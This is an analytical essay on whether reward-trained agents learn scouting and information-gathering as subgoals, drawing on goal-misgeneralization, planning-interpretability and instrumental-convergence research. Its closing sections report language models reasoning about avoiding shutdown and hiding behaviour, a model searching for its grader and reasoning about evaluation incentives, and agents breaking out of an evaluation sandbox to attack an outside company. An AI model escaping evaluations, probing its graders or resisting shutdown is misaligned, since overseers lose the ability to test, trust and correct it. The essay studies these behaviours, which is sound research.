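Psychologists use a similar method to tell habits from goals in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full, and measures whether it keeps pressing when the lever no longer delivers food. Classic versions, according to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), paired the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. A rat that presses to get the food should stop, while one that presses out of habit should carry on, because nothing has changed its tendency to press. Withholding the food during the test prevents the rat from learning anything new about the lever, much as freezing a network's parameters prevents an agent from learning during a test.

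*Predictive representations* (2024) reports that animals tend to pass this test after moderate training or on complex tasks, and to fail it after extensive training. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had far more practice than any rat, which suggests they would fail, but their tasks were also much more complex, which suggests they would pass. There is also no strong reason to expect networks to form habits under the same conditions as brains.

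A researcher would run the test on scouting by making the information worthless. In the invented StarCraft case, removing the defensive build would leave the agent with no choice to make. Scouting would then lower its win rate from 48% to 46%, so an agent that scouts only to make a better choice should stop scouting.

Unlike a rat, which can feel that it is full, a frozen network can respond to a missing build only if its inputs show that the build is gone. Even then, an agent that always had both builds in training may never have learned what a missing one implies. If it keeps scouting, it may be acting from habit, or it may have a real subgoal and fail to recognise that the subgoal no longer helps. The researcher could reduce this problem by sometimes removing unimportant buildings during training, so the agent gets used to having fewer options.

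An agent with a drive also fails the test, for a different reason. Removing the defensive build makes the information useless for winning but leaves just as much to find out, so the agent keeps scouting. Similarly, a rat that had come to like the click of the lever would keep pressing it when full. The other two changes in the table would then help distinguish a drive from a habit. An agent with a drive should stop scouting if the game shows it the opponent's build, while an agent with a habit should continue.

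Passing the test isn't conclusive either. Any unfamiliar change to the inputs might disrupt a habit of scouting, which would make the agent seem to have understood that scouting was pointless. A good control would remove an equally prominent option that has nothing to do with the opponent's build. An agent with the goal of finding out should keep scouting in that version.

### Keys that the agent could not use

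The best-known example of a trained agent pursuing a means to reward beyond the point where it is useful comes from a maze game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by touching it and used up one key to open each chest. It earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for the keys. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. After 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, the researchers placed the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so it could use only half of the keys.

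The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

Training had given the agent no reason to learn when to stop collecting keys. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and collecting all the keys was never a mistake. The discount factor of 0.999 per step also penalized delay only slightly, so a 50-step detour reduced the value of the next chest by only about 5%.

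Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but they do not report how many surplus keys it picked up. Their numerical evidence is that its average reward was much lower on the test levels, which could be partly because there were fewer chests to open.

It is also unclear which of the four readings fits. The agent found keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a fixed series of moves. But its network had no memory, and a simple tendency to head for anything that looks like a key would explain most of its behaviour, including its attempts to reach the pictures in the corner. That tendency resembles a drive in that it continues when keys are useless, but the sight of a key triggers it, as with a habit. The experiment does show that an agent rewarded only for an end can learn to pursue the means even when they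 don't serve that end.

Scouting could go the same way if looking was useful in almost every training game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common exceptions must be to prevent this. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of levels with more keys than chests from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training, agents kept giving too much priority to keys until this share reached about one in ten.

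In their theoretical explanation, a share α of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the substitute, and training gets within ε of the best possible average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, an agent can pursue the substitute everywhere and still count as successfully trained.

In the StarCraft case, suppose that scouting is pointless in 1% of training games and lowers the chance of winning those games by 2 percentage points. An agent that always scouts has an overall win rate only 0.02 percentage points lower than one that stops scouting when it is pointless. By the standard used earlier, distinguishing a 2-point difference from chance takes about 2,500 of those games, or 250,000 training games in total. A large system can play that many, but the pressure to stop scouting is very weak compared with the pressure on everything else that training changes.

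Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret on levels with few chests, so these methods give it more of those levels. The most advanced method worked at every nonzero share of such levels they tested, but only when the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly. When the method had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. Agents rarely did well by luck on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much they could improve.

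The share of training levels that must break the usual pattern varies between games. In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on such levels ran to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

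### A useless key and a language model

Language models can show a similar attraction without any training on the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded in all 100 attempts.

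The researchers then removed the door and left the key. This is close to a devaluation test, because the key lost its use while the model's parameters stayed the same. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% took it towards the key.

The model did not pick up the key in 83% of attempts, which suggests that it usually took account of whether the key was useful. The attempts in which it did pick up the key are harder to interpret. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, and a model trained on many descriptions of games may expect a key to matter. Taking a key just in case would be sensible for a player who suspected a hidden door, but the model could see the whole map. Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible map partly because language models, including the strongest available, did poorly on maps with hidden areas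 and often retraced their steps. In a test of scouting, such failures would be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in finding out.

### What OpenAI Five's memory could predict

Because OpenAI Five's intentions were hard to infer from its play, Berner and colleagues added readouts, small networks trained to predict future events from the agent's internal memory. One was the network that ranked heroes for the ward-buying script. Others predicted which team would win and whether a hero would soon help destroy each enemy building.

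The readout for buildings worked as follows:

1. At each moment, it received the current contents of the memory that controlled one hero.
2. It gave a number for each enemy building, which was higher if the hero was likely to help destroy that building soon. A discount with a horizon of two minutes reduced the number for later events, so it was not an ordinary probability.
3. Training compared these numbers with what happened. OpenAI Five learned from segments of about 30 seconds, and many segments ended before the outcome was known. For those, the readout's own prediction at the end of the segment served as the correct answer, so information about the outcome gradually spread back to earlier moments.
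4. Training adjusted only the readout. The researchers blocked it from changing the agent's memory, so the readout could use only what the memory already contained.

They did let the readout for winning have a very small influence on the rest of the network.

Berner and colleagues examined the predictions for the first game against OG. In several cases, the readouts predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and they did. In a few others, the prediction left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map. When the heroes Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower, the numbers for both rose. Enemy heroes then chased them away, and the numbers fell back to zero. Half a minute later, the computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower without them.

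Berner and colleagues cautiously describe this as a plan that the heroes made and gave up, but the same numbers would appear if the memory only recorded the situation. A hero standing next to a weak tower with no enemies nearby will probably help to destroy it, and a good spectator could predict that without knowing the hero's intentions. The researchers could have tested this explanation by training a second readout on the agent's current inputs and checking whether the memory predicted more. They could also have altered the memory so that it predicted an attack on a different tower, and checked whether the hero went there. The paper reports neither test for the buildings.

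A goal has to affect what the agent does, and should keep doing so after a first attempt fails, so a prediction that can be read out of the agent is not enough to count as a goal. For example, after OpenAI Five killed three human heroes about 18 minutes into the game, its readout for winning gave its team a 95% chance of victory. That number reflected the state of the game, but the experiment didn't show that it influenced the heroes' next moves.

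Berner and colleagues list no readout for scouting. They could have built one with the same method, for instance to predict where a hero would place its next ward, or which unseen part of the map the team would soon uncover. They could then have had another hero reveal that area while the first was on its way. If the prediction dropped and the first hero turned back, it was probably going there for information. If it continued, it may have had another reason to go.

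### Plans that researchers can edit

Later studies changed the contents of a game-playing network. They used Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The networks learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of the game to plan with. In the standard setup, the agent earned 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it placed on a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off a target, and lost 0.1 at every step. The many pushes needed to bring a box near its target earned nothing.

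In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained readouts to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The readouts were far more accurate when given the network's memory than when given only a picture of the board, a comparison that is missing for OpenAI Five. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate when the agent was made to stand still for five steps, so the network was improving its plan before the agent moved.

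Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route. They changed the agent's memory so that it stopped marking the short route for use and marked the start of the long one instead. This made the agent take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. Random changes of the same size succeeded in about 30%. When the agent had to push a box along the route, the targeted changes worked in 56% to 81% of cases and random ones in 4% to 32%. The stored plan therefore helped control what the agent did.

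Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested edits on difficult levels from the standard collection. They also compared several kinds of readout:

| What the readout predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86 | 49% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72 | 7% |
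| Which box the agent will move next | 74 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54 | 4.6% |

F1 is a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Of these, the next target is the closest to what people would call a goal. The readout could predict it to some extent, but editing it had almost no effect. The network may never have used this information, or it may have used it in a form that the edit missed. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, and the rest of the memory still contained the old plan.

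When the editing stopped, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it. This is consistent with the agent using its plan as a means to solve the puzzle, since an agent that pursued the route for its own sake would have had no reason to change back.

The same network also did something similar to scouting, although nothing in Sokoban is hidden. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in circles, although each step reduced its reward. Its readable plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The researchers then trained a version with a small bonus for standing still, too small to cancel the penalty for a step. This version replaced some of the walking with standing still, but spent the same total time on such delays. The original network therefore probably walked in circles to gain time for planning. It accepted a penalty to choose better later, although it received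 no reward for the planning itself.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan more exactly. The network's memory has 96 grids of numbers, each covering the whole board, and 59 of them stored planned movements. For example, a high number on a square in one grid meant the agent would push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what these 59 grids had kept from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. When the researchers directly changed the grids for box movements, the agent took the different action they had chosen in 86% of cases.

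The researchers also traced how the network built a plan. It extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hit a wall, a negative signal travelled back along it and erased it. When two routes remained, the stronger suppressed the weaker. The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network did not compare complete plans and choose the best. The later study found that routes compete, which is closer to such a search, and that four other trained networks had the same basic mechanisms.

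Editing a model's internal activity doesn't always produce the intended action, even when a readout of that activity predicts well. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of a model's internal activity during reasoning predicted how settled the model was on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the length of the reasoning alone. But in one test, pushing the same activity towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. According to the paper, the activity may still influence the action in some way these edits could not control.

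The equivalent experiment for scouting would need a game with fog of war. Researchers would look for activity that predicts which hidden area the agent is about to inspect, change it to a different area, and see whether the agent goes there instead. Even if it did, the agent might have planned to attack that area rather than learn about it. The activity would be better evidence of a subgoal of finding out if it disappeared as soon as another unit revealed the area. Straka and colleagues' agent for Generals.io had a part that tracked where the hidden enemy general might be, but estimating the general's location is different from planning to discover it.

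### What it takes to have a goal

These experiments don't settle whether a scouting agent has a goal, partly because researchers disagree about what a goal is. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that training an agent with a reward need not make it aim at the reward. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may be aimed at something else or at nothing. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose to get the reward and leave its task undone rather than complete the task and get no reward.

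On this view, a reward of +1 for winning shows only that scouting survived a process that favoured wins. It doesn't show that AlphaStar aims to win, let alone that it scouts in order to win. Scouting could fit any of the four readings, so its origin and its present purpose need separate evidence.

The critic may predict more wins after a scouting trip, but this doesn't prove that the policy scouts for that reason either. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted the most reward when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level. They then made the wall passable. If the policy had been seeking the states the critic valued most, the agent would have stayed by the wall, but it continued through it in all 114 cases.

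In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the game, including PPO, which trained OpenAI Five. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a disagreement with the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's objection is strongest for programs that search for moves with the highest expected result. Obscuro does this in fog-of-war chess, so it makes a scouting move when its search estimates that the move will help it win.

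Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019 that training might produce a "mesa-optimizer", a network that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, and that those goals might differ from the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues consider their Sokoban network an example. Its planning process attaches a value to each route that leaves out the penalty of 0.1 per step. This difference from the reward does little harm because the network still tends to choose short routes, which connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the longer ones.

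By this standard, an agent has a subgoal of finding out only if its network compares possible actions partly by what they would reveal. The Sokoban results make this more plausible for agents such as AlphaStar because they show that planning can develop without a built-in model of the game, but they don't show that it developed in those agents. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without any internal search, so the surplus keys are not evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

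The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal workings. Arghal and colleagues note that researchers turned this idea into a formal measure in 2024, based on how well an assumed set of preferences predicts what an agent does. Langosco and colleagues used a related method to compare two explanations of paths they had constructed through a grid. One was that the agent was heading for a particular square, and the other was that it was responding in a fixed way to whatever was directly in front of it. The first explanation received a probability above 99.9% for paths that led reliably to the wrong square, but only about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large games.

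A simpler version could work for scouting. One model would predict AlphaStar's scouting trips from the game clock alone. Another would also use the time since AlphaStar last saw the enemy base and the enemy builds that its observations had not yet ruled out. If the second model predicted scouting in new games much better, it would be reasonable on Dennett's view to say that AlphaStar scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. Games in which a scout dies early would be especially informative, because an agent should send another scout if it wants the information but not if it is following a fixed habit.

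Behaviour alone is still limited evidence of an agent's goals. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and that agents with different internal goals may act alike. In most games, an agent that scouts to win and one with a drive to find out would both send a second worker. Predicting behaviour can distinguish these agents only if the information is useless in some of the games.

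### Paying for information directly

Designers can also reward an agent for gathering information, as Huang and colleagues did for StarCraft. The agent gets the same reward even when the information brings no extra wins. In the version of the StarCraft case with no defensive build, a scouting trip lowers the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, or 0.04 on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Any information reward above 0.04 per trip would outweigh this loss, so further training would preserve the pointless scouting instead of removing it.

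Small rewards can also have large effects if the agent can collect them repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for a simple case. An agent waits in one place for a long time, loses 1 point passing through a second, earns a large reward in a third, and then returns to the start. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the large reward is 20 points. An agent that keeps repeating this loop earns 19 points every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step.

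Now suppose the designers try to encourage the agent by giving it 1 point in the second place instead of taking 1 away. Going round earns about 0.21 points per step, but staying in the second place earns 1. The agent will stay there and never collect the large reward. Under the original reward, it loses 1 point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

The problem arises in the example because the agent can rarely achieve the end but can repeat the means as often as it likes. Scouting is somewhat similar, since a game has only one result but the agent can scout many times. If each new sighting earned 0.01, fifty extra sightings would be worth as much as a 25-point rise in the chance of winning. An agent might then prolong a game it could already win. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the simple example, and a real game eventually ends, so the loss would usually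 be smaller.

An information reward doesn't guarantee that an agent develops a drive to find things out, because the agent could learn a fixed routine that happens to collect the reward. A drive can also develop without a reward for it, as when the agent in the keys experiment came to seek keys although it earned nothing for them. An information reward encourages scouting even when it is useless, while a reward for the result discourages useless scouting, though sometimes very weakly.

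Rewarding information-gathering early in training and removing the reward later might not give designers the benefits of both. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some reason for caution. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and used some of the pairs to rank the objects. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, this simple ranking predicted which object an agent would reach more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences. Agents continued to favour colours and shapes from the first stage after the second stage had stopped rewarding them. The experiment tested preferences for objects rather than for information, but if a preference for finding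 out persisted in the same way, an agent that learned to scout for a reward might keep scouting for its own sake after the reward had gone.

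## What scouting shows about subgoals that arise from a final reward

An agent that learns to scout because scouting helps it win would illustrate the broader claim that agents with very different goals tend to adopt some of the same means. Most discussion of this claim is about survival and resources, and less is about information.

### Information in the original lists

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems will show certain tendencies, including self-improvement, unless something counteracts them. Omohundro expected intelligent systems to find a way to improve themselves. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, describes a chess robot that would benefit from money because it could buy knowledge through chess books and tutors. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives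 further reasons for a chess player to get resources, resist changes to its goal, copy itself and improve its algorithms. Chess players can see the whole board, so the player in this example has no reason to scout it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, some means improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom sorted these means into five groups: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He placed information under cognitive enhancement and expected agents to value many kinds of it because it improves their decisions.

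The claim about information has limits beyond the requirement that a fact be able to change a decision. Bostrom notes that an agent needs less knowledge of its own if it has reliable expert advice, and that it may prefer not to learn something if learning it takes time or effort. Ignorance can even be an advantage when others can tell what the agent knows, as in the earlier example of the two drivers. Bostrom's thesis therefore predicts scouting under much the same conditions as the invented StarCraft case suggested.

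Bostrom also describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could keep checking that it has made them correctly for as long as it had no better use for its resources, because each check slightly reduces the chance of a mistake. In the tiger problem, by contrast, the agent stopped listening because every listen carried a penalty.

Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Omohundro's drives are means to a goal, but the drive described in the previous section leads an agent to seek information that cannot help it.

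### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, which are simpler than POMDPs because the agent always sees the true state. They kept an environment's rules fixed and worked out which actions are best for most possible rewards.

For example, an agent might come to a fork where going left leads to one permanent outcome and going right leaves a choice between two. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The best outcome is on the right in four of them, so an optimal agent goes right in two thirds of the cases. The general theorem applies when one branch contains a copy of all the other's long-run outcomes. Among all the rearrangements of any reward, at least as many make the larger branch the better choice as make the smaller one better.

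Turner and colleagues considered Pac-Man without its usual score. Dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves many outcomes possible. Most possible rewards, including ones unrelated to eating dots, therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately.

They defined the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over many possible reward functions R:

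POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over where it started, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or leave for one other place and stay there, has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

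These theorems apply to optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend further, but left suboptimal policies and partly hidden environments to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) no longer required optimality. Its results cover decision-makers that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their settings, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the prediction of power-seeking holds for trained networks insofar as the learned policy optimises the reward it was trained on. Turner's essay of the same year, discussed in the previous section, questioned whether training produces such policies.

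Another gap is that the agent in a Markov decision process already knows the state, so it has no information to scout for. Scouting also doesn't have to give the agent more options. In the invented StarCraft example, the agent can choose between the same two builds whether or not it scouts, and what the worker sees only helps it choose the right one.

One could try to close this gap by treating each belief state as a state, a standard way to turn a POMDP into a Markov decision process. The counting argument would then require moving rewards freely between beliefs. Some of the rearranged rewards would be information rewards, because they would reward the agent simply for being certain or uncertain. A reward for the result of a game cannot be rearranged this freely, so the theorem does not carry over directly.

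### How many goals make a look worthwhile

A different calculation gives a rough idea of how widely information is useful. Suppose there are two equally likely hidden situations and two possible acts. A goal assigns a value to each act in each situation, and each of these four values is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the agent looks, it learns the situation before it acts.

For half of these random goals, the same act is best in both situations, so looking is worthless. For the other half, looking raises the expected result by half of the smaller of two differences, one for each situation, between the better and the worse act. If looking lowers the result by c, the share of goals for which it is still worthwhile is:

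½ × (1 − 2c)⁴, for c up to ½

Looking is worthwhile for 50% of random goals when it is free, 33% when c is 0.05, 20% when c is 0.1 and 6% when c is 0.2. More choices make information useful for more goals. With five acts and five situations, the same act is best in every situation for only one random goal in 625, so a free look helps with 99.8% of them.

Real goals are less random than those in the calculation. A strong economy helps a StarCraft player against almost any opponent, which reduces the value of knowing which opponent the player faces. Still, the calculation supports Bostrom's cautious version of the claim. Information is useful for many goals when gathering it takes few resources and the agent has many ways to respond, and for far fewer goals when gathering it takes a lot of resources.

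### The argument from games, step by step

The theory gives reasons to expect scouting. To use a game-playing agent as evidence that a final reward actually produced it, one needs an argument like this:

1. The designers rewarded the agent only for the result.
2. Scouting uses up time, units or safety.
3. The agent scouts.
4. Nothing else explains its scouting, such as human examples, a script or a trip made for another purpose.
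5. The scouting therefore arose from the reward for the result.

The second step is necessary because a useless habit can survive if it doesn't reduce the reward, like the wheat-farming agents' habit of reading a random number. "Subgoal" also has a weak meaning here. The conclusion is about where the behaviour came from, and the agent may have only the skill, without internally representing information-gathering as a goal.

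| Agent | 1. Only the result rewarded | 2. Scouting has a price | 3. It scouts | 4. No other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, final version | Nearly; also for matching human builds | Yes | Yes, but reportedly badly | **Fails:** human replays |
| OpenAI Five | **Fails:** gold, survival and more | Time and danger; a script bought the wards | Placed wards, but no published counts | **Fails:** shaped reward and script |
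| OpenAI Five, trained on results alone | Yes | As above | **Unknown** | Partly; a script bought the wards |
| Hide-and-seek seekers | **Fails:** rewarded for seeing | Little | Probably search | **Fails:** direct reward |
| Faster hider of Chen and colleagues | Yes, for surviving | Yes, danger | Probably | Probably, though the benefit is unclear |
| DeepNash | Yes, apart from a training adjustment | Yes, pieces | **Unclear:** may have lost pieces in ordinary attacks | Mostly; some rules added later |
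| Ataraxos | Yes, apart from terms encouraging variety | Yes, pieces | **Not counted** | No human games |
| Generals.io agent | Yes | Yes, moves and armies | **Not measured** | **Unclear:** expansion also reveals the map |
| Cartpole and wheat agents that buy observations | Yes, for the task minus the price | Yes | Yes, counted | Yes |

Obscuro is not in the table because no training reward shaped its policy.

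The argument works for the small agents in the last row, although they never had to discover a long scouting trip.

The larger agents fall short in different ways. Among agents that had to move to look, the faster hider comes closest, but the opponent it watched followed a script and had no hidden plan to discover.

### Objections

Strategy games are designed to make players look for hidden information, but they are a fair test of the thesis because it concerns situations where a means is useful. The rules give the agent a reason to scout, but it still has to discover the scouting trip and learn how to respond to what it finds. Results from games cannot establish how often looking for information is useful in other situations. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are partly hidden, but the invented StarCraft case showed that hidden information alone does not make scouting useful.

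The known cases are also a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to publish agents that beat champions than failed training runs, and commentators pick out the most striking moves. One sound example is enough to show that a final reward can produce information-gathering, but this bias makes it much harder to judge whether final rewards tend to produce it. Some failures are on record, such as the agents of Liu and colleagues that never learned to read the sign, but the number of unreported failures is unknown. A fair estimate of how often final rewards produce information-gathering would require researchers to choose a set of games in advance and report every run.

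Another limit is that the thesis compares many final goals, while almost all of the large agents had the same goal of beating an opponent. Comparing StarCraft with Stratego does not help much, because the rules also differ. The small experiments had more varied goals, such as growing wheat, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but each also had its own rules.

Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example suggests a better design, with the same rules but different rewards. Researchers could train agents on one StarCraft map with fog, rewarding some for winning and others for surviving ten minutes, finishing with the most minerals or destroying a particular building. If gathering information is a convergent subgoal, agents should scout under most rewards where the best plan depends on hidden facts. An agent rewarded for minerals should keep its workers mining instead of scouting if its opponent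 never attacks. None of the experiments described so far uses this design.

AlphaStar, by contrast, was reportedly weak at scouting. If better scouting would have won it more games, training failed to develop a useful subgoal even in a very strong agent. The chicken-and-egg problem described earlier is one way this can happen.

This objection shows that we can't infer that a subgoal will appear just because it would be useful. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's thesis, which mainly concerns agents that reason about means and ends far better than people do. Bostrom expected agents to recognise more of their instrumental reasons as they became more intelligent. AlphaStar may not reason about means and ends at all, so its weak scouting is not a clear counterexample, and good scouting would not have been strong confirmation.

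Scouting in these games ends with the match, and the agent has no use for the information afterward. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, by contrast, starts from a goal that extends into the future. Scouting can show that training credits a sacrifice made minutes before the result, but it is little evidence about whether an agent would pursue anything from one task to the next. The maze agent that collected useless keys does show that a behavior learned as a means to a reward can carry over to new levels, but each level was a separate episode with the same kind of objects.

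### Agents built on language models

Developers now often train language models with verifiable rewards, which a program gives when, for example, a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. These rewards are similar to a reward for winning. But the models first learn from human text, which contains plenty of advice to look, check and ask, so they fail the fourth step of the argument, as AlphaStar does. Experiments can still measure what a reward for the task adds.

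Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found that training models only to complete tasks often adds little exploration. They placed models in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games for up to 100 steps, gave them no task and asked them to learn as much as they could. They then measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions that each model discovered. Models trained only to complete tasks explored narrowly and kept repeating familiar actions. When the researchers alternated this training with a reward for discovery, the models explored more and later did better on tasks.

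The first result is weak evidence about scouting, because a model without a task has no final goal that information could help it reach. The improvement on later tasks is more relevant, because it suggests that there was useful information to find and that training on the task reward had not taught the models to look for it.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports a contrary result. In this 2026 experiment, a model looked up passages before answering questions and earned 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. A second version also earned up to 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The simpler reward led to a larger increase in the range of problems the model could solve. The comparison is imperfect because a computer fault stopped the second version's training after 700 of 1,000 steps. The original model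 also tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so training could reinforce some of these varied habits without having to teach the model to search.

Other tests show that models may fail to seek information they lack. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 42 people at a version of Battleship in which players can ask questions about the hidden ships. Many models had trouble asking informative questions. The researchers added a procedure that raised the expected information from each question by up to 0.227 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Because the gain came from this procedure, it does not show what models would learn from a reward for winning.

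*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of a task with "xxxx" and recorded whether models asked what they were supposed to do. Each model gave ten responses in each of 400 situations. In some responses, the model acknowledged that the task was missing and then acted anyway. Noticing that information is missing is evidently not enough to make a model seek it. Shen and colleagues' untrained model had much the same problem.

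Tests of other instrumental behaviour show more clearly that models do it more often when it is useful. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office-like computer tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it in about 8% of runs where it helped and less than 1% where it did not. This resembles the devaluation test, although none of the seven tasks measured information-gathering. The models also rarely broke the rules while the official procedure worked.

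More training on a final reward does not necessarily strengthen the subgoals that arise from it. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one model at 16 points in its training with 76 prompts about matters such as avoiding shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers that expressed instrumental reasoning was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 69% of verdicts on average, so the exact levels are uncertain. The evidence is also limited because the answers were only text and resisting shutdown does not help a model solve a mathematics problem.

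The closest parallel to scouting may be a model that tries to find out how it will be graded. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about rewards and oversight, and more often searched its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there. In one test, its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when it learned that a high score would prevent its release, but not when a low score would. The reasoning therefore depended on the incentives in the task, as one would expect if it were a means to something else. But most of these measurements concern what the model wrote, so they don't show that it would give something up to inspect a grader.

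Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked an outside company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, they judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

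That looks like scouting for the sake of a final score, but its origin is much harder to trace than in a game. AlphaStar's designers published its reward, while outsiders do not know everything these agents were rewarded for in training. The agents had also learned from human text, which includes many accounts of tests, graders and cheating. Their written reasoning provides evidence of purpose that AlphaStar's replays cannot, but it does not show whether they learned to investigate a scorer from human text, from rewards for passing tests, or from both.
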